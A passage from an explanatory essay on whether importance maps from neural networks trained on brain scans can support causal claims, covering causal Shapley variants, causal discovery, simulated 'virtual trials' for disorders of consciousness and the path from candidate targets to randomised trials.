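| Each affects the other | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The rows have the same patient, model and data and differ only in the user's assumption, which determines whether amyloid gets any credit. Interventional Shapley values would be 0 and 2 in every row.

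Heskes and colleagues have a good case if the reader wants to know how a real change in amyloid would alter the network's output, and Janzing and colleagues do if the reader wants to know which inputs the network uses. But both approaches measure a feature's effect on the output, not on the disease. In the earlier example, a network that relies only on shrinkage has an output of 0.82 for a person with shrinkage and 0.5 on average. Shrinkage therefore gets a causal Shapley value of 0.32, although preventing it would help nobody.

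A variant called do-Shapley replaces the model's output with the real outcome. For shrinkage in the same person it gives

E[D | do(A present)] − E[D] = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

When all the features are effects of the disease or unrelated to it, do-Shapley gives each one a score of 0. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, both blood glucose and breakfast get this score. The scores are causally correct, since neither feature causes diabetes in their model, but they would be useless to a doctor trying to interpret the glucose reading.

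Do-Shapley gave shrinkage a value of zero because of the diagram the user drew. If the user had drawn an arrow from shrinkage to disease and left out the pathology, the value would have been 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and the data would have been consistent with that result too.

### Where the causal diagram comes from

Heskes and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a complete causal model from the user, so their method needs only a partial order of the features, such as genes before brain structure and brain structure before symptoms. Within each group, the user also has to say whether the features are related because of a common cause or because they influence one another. This requires much less knowledge than a complete model, but a user who can provide it already knows a good deal about the causes of the disease.

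*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) warns that even with a correct causal diagram, users must first check whether the diagram and the data together determine the scores. When they don't, two causal models fitted to the same data may give different scores. In the shrinkage example, a user might cautiously draw a hidden pathology that causes both shrinkage and disease, as well as an arrow from shrinkage to disease. The data would then be compatible with shrinkage having no effect on disease or a large one.

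Checking used to be laborious because it covered every combination of features, which meant 32 for five features. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that checking the features one at a time is enough. This makes the method more practical, though the user must still supply the diagram.

An alternative is to infer the causal diagram from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with the PC algorithm, which tests whether pairs of features become independent once other features are known. The results can rule out many diagrams. But when only shrinkage and disease are measured, the only result is that they are associated, which could be because shrinkage causes disease, disease causes shrinkage, or a hidden factor causes both.

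Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, tested how well such methods work on brain images. They gave each simulated person a different anatomy by deforming a standard brain in ways learned from 50 healthy people. They then enlarged or shrank chosen regions according to an outside variable that could represent, for example, age. The resulting volumes were within about 3% of their targets, so the researchers knew the causal effects almost exactly.

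They tested whether five common discovery methods could recover the diagram, and found that the methods had limited ability to suppress spurious links. These brains had only one or two outside causes, which the researchers had measured. Real data also contain unmeasured biology and scanner effects, and Libert-Scott and colleagues think a complete causal diagram for them is most likely impossible to obtain. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) similarly argues that images alone do not contain enough information to identify causal links, but can help when combined with medical knowledge.

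### Building a causal case from a map

Defenders of importance maps can accept all of this and reply that a map doesn't have to establish a cause on its own. Researchers can't run an experiment on each of thousands of brain connections, but a map can narrow down which ones to test. An effect can also lead researchers to its cause. If a map highlights a shrunken region, pathologists can examine tissue from that region, which may contain pathology that the scan could not show.

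This is a reasonable way to use a map, and some researchers already describe their results in these terms. In *NeuroAlign*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect mild cognitive impairment and mapped the features it emphasised. They call these candidate patterns "model-derived attributions rather than validated clinical or causal biomarkers". The main risk is that the shortlist leaves out the cause. In the earlier example, keeping only features with a positive permutation score would have discarded the trace.

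The candidates then need other kinds of evidence. The hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease is a good example because researchers have studied it in many ways.

Time order can rule out one direction of causation. If the hippocampus shrinks before symptoms appear, the symptoms did not cause the shrinkage. Repeated scans of people at risk do show shrinkage before dementia, but an earlier pathology could still cause both, with the shrinkage appearing first.

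The same limit applies to brain activity over seconds. In *Reconstructing brain causal dynamics for subject and task fingerprints*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to functional MRI in which each region's activity depends on other regions' activity in the current scan and the one before, 0.72 seconds earlier. They describe the fitted connections as causal signatures and use them to identify people and tasks. The connections are useful for prediction, but the researchers did not stimulate any region to test whether the others responded as the model implied. If one region drives two others with different delays, the one that responds first will appear to influence the one that responds later.

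Genetic variants can serve as natural experiments, because parents pass them on largely at random and a later disease cannot change them. If a variant made shrinkage more common without affecting the pathology, carriers in the numerical example would have more shrinkage but no more disease, which correctly suggests that shrinkage is not a cause. Suppose instead that the variant raised the share of carriers with the pathology from 50% to 60%. Shrinkage and disease would both rise to 58% among carriers, and a researcher who thought the variant acted directly on shrinkage would wrongly conclude that shrinkage causes the disease.

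APOE ε4, the best-known genetic risk factor for late-onset Alzheimer's disease, promotes the build-up of amyloid, so a link between the variant, a smaller hippocampus and dementia does not show that the smaller hippocampus came first in the causal chain. The genetic evidence about amyloid is clearer. Some mutations in the gene for amyloid precursor protein cause Alzheimer's disease in middle age, and a rare variant of the same gene reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease.

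Brain lesions show the effects of losing a region. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus on both sides, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events. The operation also removed neighbouring tissue, so by Woodward's standard it was not a clean intervention on the hippocampus. Later patients with damage largely confined to the hippocampus also had memory loss, though it was often milder. These cases are strong evidence that hippocampal damage causes memory loss, one of the main symptoms of Alzheimer's disease, but no evidence that it starts the disease, since these patients did not develop amyloid plaques as a result.

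An advantage of stimulation is that researchers can switch it on and off at random times in the same person. For example, a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch, which shows that activity there can cause movement. But the hippocampus is too deep for magnetic pulses to reach directly, and stimulating a region for a few seconds reveals little about a disease that develops over decades.

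For Alzheimer's disease, this evidence supports a causal chain in which amyloid leads to the loss of hippocampal cells, which in turn impairs memory, though many of the steps between amyloid and cell death remain uncertain. Anatomists found the hippocampal link decades before researchers trained neural networks on brain scans, although an importance map could also have suggested it.

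## From an important feature to a treatment

Amyloid is one of the best-supported causes of Alzheimer's disease, but reducing it does not always help patients. The drug verubecestat blocks an enzyme that helps cut amyloid from its parent protein. It sharply lowered amyloid levels in the spinal fluid, yet people with mild to moderate dementia declined about as fast on it as on a placebo. In a second trial, people who did not yet have dementia did slightly worse on some measures of memory and thinking when they took the drug. A rare gene variant that protects against Alzheimer's affects the same cutting step, but its carriers have it from birth.

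Showing that something causes a disease is therefore not enough to show that changing it will treat the disease. Doctors must be able to reach the target, changing it must still help at the patient's stage of disease, and the change must be safe. Once someone has dementia, brain cells may go on dying whether or not new amyloid forms. The enzyme that verubecestat blocks also has other functions in the brain, which may be why the drug did harm.

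Doctors' tools determine which parts of the brain they can reach. Reaching the thalamus, a relay hub deep in the brain, used to require surgery. UCLA Health's *Scientists jump-start two people's brains after coma* describes researchers aiming focused ultrasound at it instead. The changes in the two patients were small, and with so few people it is hard to rule out natural recovery.

### Outcome and benefit

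Even a good treatment may help only some patients, so researchers look for features that identify them. The benefit for patient i is the difference between two outcomes:

benefitᵢ = Yᵢ(with treatment) − Yᵢ(without treatment)

Y could be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. But a randomised trial makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average, so the difference between their recovery rates estimates the treatment's average benefit. Comparing that difference between people with and without a feature shows whether the feature predicts benefit.

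The table shows an invented antidepressant trial. It divides the same patients in half twice, once by severity and once by an EEG pattern unrelated to severity.

| Patients | Recover on drug | Recover on placebo | Benefit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Severe symptoms | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| EEG pattern present | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| EEG pattern absent | 45% | 55% | −10 |

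Severity strongly predicts recovery in both arms but does not predict benefit from the drug. A doctor deciding whom to treat needs to know about the EEG pattern, because the drug helps people who have it and harms people who don't. Yet the pattern would not help a network predict recovery if the network were trained without data on who took the drug, because half of the patients with the pattern recover and so do half of those without it. If the network were trained only on people who took the drug, severity would still rank higher, because it would make a difference of 30 points and the EEG pattern only 20.

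Predicting benefit also takes more data. Each half of the trial has half the patients, and the errors in the two estimates add up. Detecting a difference in benefit between the halves therefore takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average benefit of the same size.

Models of antidepressant response show how easily the two kinds of prediction get confused. In 2016 Adam Chekroud and colleagues trained a model on people who had all taken citalopram, using mostly questionnaire answers to predict who would recover. It was about 65% accurate in that trial. In another trial it was about 60% accurate for people on escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, and 51% for people on a combination of two other drugs. The escitalopram result is a modest but real replication of the model's ability to predict outcome. With about 150 people in each group, chance could easily produce the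 gap between 60% and 51%, so the gap is weak evidence that the model is specific to certain drugs. Neither trial had a placebo-only group, so the model could have been identifying people who would have recovered anyway.

Wei Wu and colleagues came closer to predicting benefit in 2020, using EEG recordings from a trial that randomly assigned people to sertraline or placebo. Their model predicted improvement on sertraline specifically, and it worked across the trial's sites. In two other groups of patients, its predictions were related to how people responded to antidepressants and to magnetic stimulation. These results are encouraging, but neither group included a comparison of sertraline with placebo, so replicating the prediction of benefit would require another randomised trial.

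### Treating a simulated brain

Randomised trials are especially difficult in disorders of consciousness, which can follow severe brain injury. Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Those in a minimally conscious state show some signs, such as following an object with their eyes. Their injuries vary widely, and they cannot consent. Luppi, Cabral and colleagues (2023), in *Computational modelling in disorders of consciousness*, describe a possible preliminary step, a "Phase 0" trial on simulated brains:

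1. Choose equations that describe how brain regions or groups of neurons influence one another.
2. Adjust the parameters until the simulated activity resembles a patient's recordings.
3. Change the model to represent the treatment, for example by adding an electrical input to one region.
4. Run the model with and without the change, score both runs, and subtract.

This differs from occluding part of a scan, which changes a network's input but not the process that produced it. A simulation also provides both outcomes for the same patient, which no real trial can do:

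simulated benefitᵢ = score(model i with treatment) − score(model i without treatment)

But this equals the patient's benefit only if the equations respond to treatment as the brain would, the recordings determine the parameters that matter, and a better score means a better outcome for the patient. A close fit to recordings made without treatment does not establish any of these. Luppi and colleagues say that current models are still rather abstract and need validation in living brains before clinical use.

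### A virtual trial of psychedelics

Alnagger, Cardone and colleagues (2025), in *A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics to Treat Patients*, built individual models of 20 unresponsive patients, 26 minimally conscious patients and 35 healthy controls. They wanted to know whether LSD or psilocybin might help the patients, on the theory that these drugs make brain activity more complex. Each model had 90 regions, and the activity z of region j followed

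dzⱼ/dt = zⱼ(aⱼ + iωⱼ − |zⱼ|²) + G × Σₖ Cⱼₖ(zₖ − zⱼ) + noise

The real part of z represents the region's functional MRI signal, and ω is the region's natural frequency. The region produces only noisy fluctuations when a is below 0 and oscillates steadily when a is above 0. C is the strength of the white-matter connection between two regions, measured in each person with diffusion MRI, and G scales all the connections together. The researchers fitted G and then nine values that set a for nine brain networks, so that the simulated correlations between regions matched the real ones.

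No patient took a drug. The researchers fitted the same kind of model to healthy volunteers on the drug and on placebo, and added the difference to each patient's parameters:

parameters on drug = patient's parameters + (volunteers' on drug − volunteers' on placebo)

To score a model, the researchers forced one region into steady oscillation for 100 seconds, then measured how far and for how long synchrony across the brain stayed above its usual level. They repeated this 100 times for every region and averaged the results. Without drugs, models of the healthy controls scored on average 6.8 points higher than those of the unresponsive patients, and models of the minimally conscious patients scored 4.1 points higher than those of the unresponsive patients.

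Simulated LSD and psilocybin raised the scores of both patient groups. Alnagger and colleagues report a larger effect in minimally conscious patients, but the evidence for this difference is weak for psilocybin. Psilocybin's test statistics for the two groups were 3.92 and 3.71, and such statistics grow with the number of patients. With 26 patients in one group and 20 in the other, equal effects would have produced a larger difference between them.

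The overall rise is also less informative than it looks. The researchers had already shown that the score was higher in models of the healthy volunteers on these drugs than on placebo. They then defined each drug as the change in parameters between those same models. This made a rise in the patients very likely, though not guaranteed, because the patients' connections differ. In a second psilocybin dataset, the volunteers' score was slightly lower on the drug than on placebo. The researchers attribute this to different people having taken the drug and the placebo. They may be right, but the direction of the effect evidently depends on which volunteers' data are used to define the drug.

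Another assumption is that a drug changes an injured brain in the same way as a healthy one. Psychedelics act mainly on one type of serotonin receptor, but the model contains no receptors, so a patient who had lost most of the cells carrying them would get the same parameter change as anyone else. Achilli, Cautru and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery from disorders of consciousness*, give a reason to doubt this assumption. They simulated zolpidem, a sleeping pill that occasionally rouses unresponsive patients, in a network of spiking neurons with different kinds of damage. The drug's effect depended mainly on the pattern and severity of damage to the inhibitory part of the network.

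Alnagger and colleagues acknowledged this assumption and tested their method on two patients who had been scanned before and during light sedation with propofol. The average difference between the simulated and real scores was almost zero in one patient and about 1 point in the other. This is a good result, but it comes from only two people and a drug with nearly the opposite effect.

In the virtual trial, unresponsive patients with stronger white-matter connections had larger simulated benefits, with a correlation of 0.66 for both drugs. Among minimally conscious patients, the best predictor of simulated benefit was the strength of correlations between regions in functional MRI. However, each drug was simulated as the same parameter change in every patient, so apart from random noise, responses could differ only because of the connections and recordings used to build each patient's model.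 The correlations therefore describe how the equations behave, and only a trial with real patients could show whether the same features predict real benefit.

Finally, the score measures a response to a simulated disturbance rather than awareness. Alnagger and colleagues acknowledge that a psychedelic might push a patient's brain into an abnormal state without improving consciousness.

### Do the recordings fix the parameters?

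In *Individualised electrophysiological neural field models for the assessment of thalamocortical function*, Lín, Tewarie and colleagues (2026) used equations closer to biology. Their model has two groups of neurons in the cortex and two in the thalamus, with parameters for the strength of the connections and the delay between them. They fitted it to EEG from 203 unresponsive patients, 270 minimally conscious patients and 74 healthy controls in Liège and Paris by matching how each recording's power was spread across frequencies.

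In both Paris and Liège, the excitatory loop between cortex and thalamus was weaker in patients than in controls. The Paris controls averaged 25 years of age and the patients about 45, so age could explain some of the difference there, but the Liège groups were of similar age. The loop was also weaker in unresponsive than in minimally conscious patients in Paris (p = 0.043), but this difference was not significant in Liège. No parameter correlated significantly with patients' scores on a bedside scale of consciousness, which weakens the case for targeting any one of them in treatment.

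The model passed a useful check on a measure of the signal's irregularity that the researchers had not used in fitting. The correlation between real and simulated recordings on this measure was 0.80, but only 0.37 for the 33 unresponsive patients in Liège. Matching untreated recordings also doesn't show that the model would respond correctly to treatment, and Lín and colleagues left simulated stimulation and drugs to future work.

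Before anyone takes that step, they will have to deal with parameters that the data do not determine. The strength of the excitatory loop is a product:

loop strength = (thalamus to cortex) × (cortex to thalamus)

The main fit estimates only this product. If the product is 12, the two connections could be 2 and 6, or 4 and 3. A treatment that adds 1 to the first connection, from thalamus to cortex, would strengthen the loop to 3 × 6 = 18 in the first case and 5 × 3 = 15 in the second. Two models that fit a patient equally well can therefore predict different responses to the same treatment. To simulate signals over time, the researchers had to estimate the connections separately, which adds parameters without adding data. They report that some estimates varied widely during fitting, so different combinations might have fitted about as well.

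### A neural network as the judge

A neural network trained on real recordings can also score a simulated treatment. In *Adversarial AI reveals mechanisms and treatments for disorders of consciousness*, Toker, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained deep networks to detect consciousness from more than 680,000 ten-second samples of brain activity. They used these networks adversarially with a brain model, similar in kind to that of Lín and colleagues, to produce realistic simulations of conscious and comatose brains. An earlier version of the work, *An AI-Driven Model of Consciousness, Its Disorders, and Their Treatment*, describes adjusting the brain model with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates and keeps the improvements. The team then simulated stimulating various brain regions at a wide range of frequencies. They identified high-frequency stimulation of the subthalamic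 nucleus, already a common target in Parkinson's disease, as a promising and little-studied option.

The search is a sensible way to generate candidates. But as with occlusion, the altered signals may be unlike any in the training data, and a network may classify them as "conscious" for unrelated reasons. Trying many regions and frequencies and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen candidate scores well because of such an error. Using the same networks to shape the brain model and to evaluate its treatment would add to the problem, because the networks' errors could already be built into the model.

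The diagnoses used as labels are uncertain too. Luppi and colleagues cite misdiagnosis rates of up to 43% in disorders of consciousness, and signs of hidden awareness in 10–15% of unresponsive patients. A network trained on bedside diagnoses could learn to detect responsiveness instead of consciousness.

Toker and colleagues do have evidence from outside the simulation. Their model reproduced known responses to brain stimulation without being programmed to. It also predicted damage to a particular pathway in the basal ganglia, and diffusion MRI from 51 patients supported this. Gene activity in brain tissue from six coma patients and a rat model of stroke supported a second prediction, a change in inhibitory connections. These results make the account of the disorder more credible. The proposed treatment, stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, is supported by electrical recordings in human patients,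 but it has not yet been shown to restore anyone's awareness.

### Stimulating a real thalamus

Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, put electrodes into the thalamus of two awake macaques, targeting the central lateral nucleus, which connects to the frontal and parietal cortex. In each run, the monkeys received one-minute bursts at 10, 50 or 200 pulses per second, or no stimulation, in a pseudorandom order. Some neurons in this nucleus fire about 50 times per second during wakefulness, so the researchers predicted that stimulation at 50 pulses per second would have little effect and that the other two rates would disturb consciousness.

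Stimulation caused long, vacant stares in which the monkeys stopped moving and seemed not to respond to their surroundings. The stimulation frequency affected how often this happened. During the episodes, two proposed measures of consciousness fell, one for the complexity of brain activity and one for how well the brain integrates information. In earlier experiments, the team had used the same method at 50 pulses per second to wake anaesthetised macaques.

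This shows that changing activity at this site changes the behaviour and brain activity of a living animal. A simulation could not establish that, because its results depend on the chosen equations, whereas here the current acted on the real thalamus with all its cells and connections. The order of frequencies also varied, so the effect is unlikely to come from the monkeys getting drowsy as the day went on.

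A monkey cannot report whether it is conscious. The researchers counted a stare as an episode only if slow brain waves increased, so that increase is partly a result of their definition, though the fall in complexity is not. Current can also spread to neighbouring nuclei and passing fibres, so the effects may not come only from the targeted nucleus.

The largest gap is between these animals and patients. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues, 2022) reports that stimulating the central thalamus also roused anaesthetised primates while the current was on. But an anaesthetised brain is intact and would recover once the drug wore off. After a severe injury, the connections that the stimulation needs may no longer exist, so stimulating the thalamus may not rouse a patient, even though it is reachable and has a causal role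 in consciousness.

### From candidate to randomised trial

A treatment claim usually builds up in roughly this order:

1. A candidate target, from an importance score, a simulation, a brain injury or a chance observation.
2. Experiments in animals or tissue that change the target and measure the effect on the disease.
3. Small studies in patients to check that doctors can reach the target safely and to find a dose.
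4. A randomised trial against a placebo or sham treatment, with an outcome that matters to patients.
5. A second randomised trial in new patients, ideally large enough to test who benefits.

Thalamic stimulation has reached the third step, and its ultrasound form is entering the fourth. The review *Awakening the Vagus* reports evidence in patients ranging from a single case to case series and cohort studies. In such studies, patients with better-preserved brains might do best after stimulation, but they might also have done best without it. Another review, *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans*, finds no clear consensus on where to stimulate.

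The RECONNECT study, described in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Restoring consciousness using deep brain stimulation of the central thalamus*, plans to compare two thalamic targets within each of two participants. It uses a crossover design, with double blinding to keep expectations from influencing the result. UCLA lists a multicentre trial that compares thalamic ultrasound with sham treatment. The thalamus became a target because doctors had long known that injuries to its central part can cause disorders of consciousness, not because of an importance score.

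Candidates suggested by AI are at an earlier stage. Freethink's *Inside a neuroscientist’s quest to cure coma* reports that Toker trained a different model to predict from a drug's structure whether it could wake people. The top candidate was saxagliptin, a diabetes drug. In the medical records of thousands of coma patients, those taking saxagliptin or drugs with similar effects woke significantly more often than the others. This finding is worth following up, but it didn't come from a randomized trial. People who take saxagliptin usually have diabetes, and a coma caused by very low blood sugar can end quickly once doctors give glucose. Unless the analysis accounted for the cause of each coma, patients on the drug could have woken more often even if it didn't help them. Toker hopes to run a clinical trial with at least 30 patients but has struggled to get funding.

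Brain targets taken directly from importance scores have made even less progress. The visual areas that Vidya and colleagues proposed as targets for treating autism are still at the first step. No treatment whose target was first identified by an importance score appears to have completed a randomised trial. By contrast, amantadine, an old antiviral drug also used for Parkinson's disease, sped up recovery after traumatic brain injury in a multicentre, double-blind randomised trial, although researchers still do not know exactly how it works.
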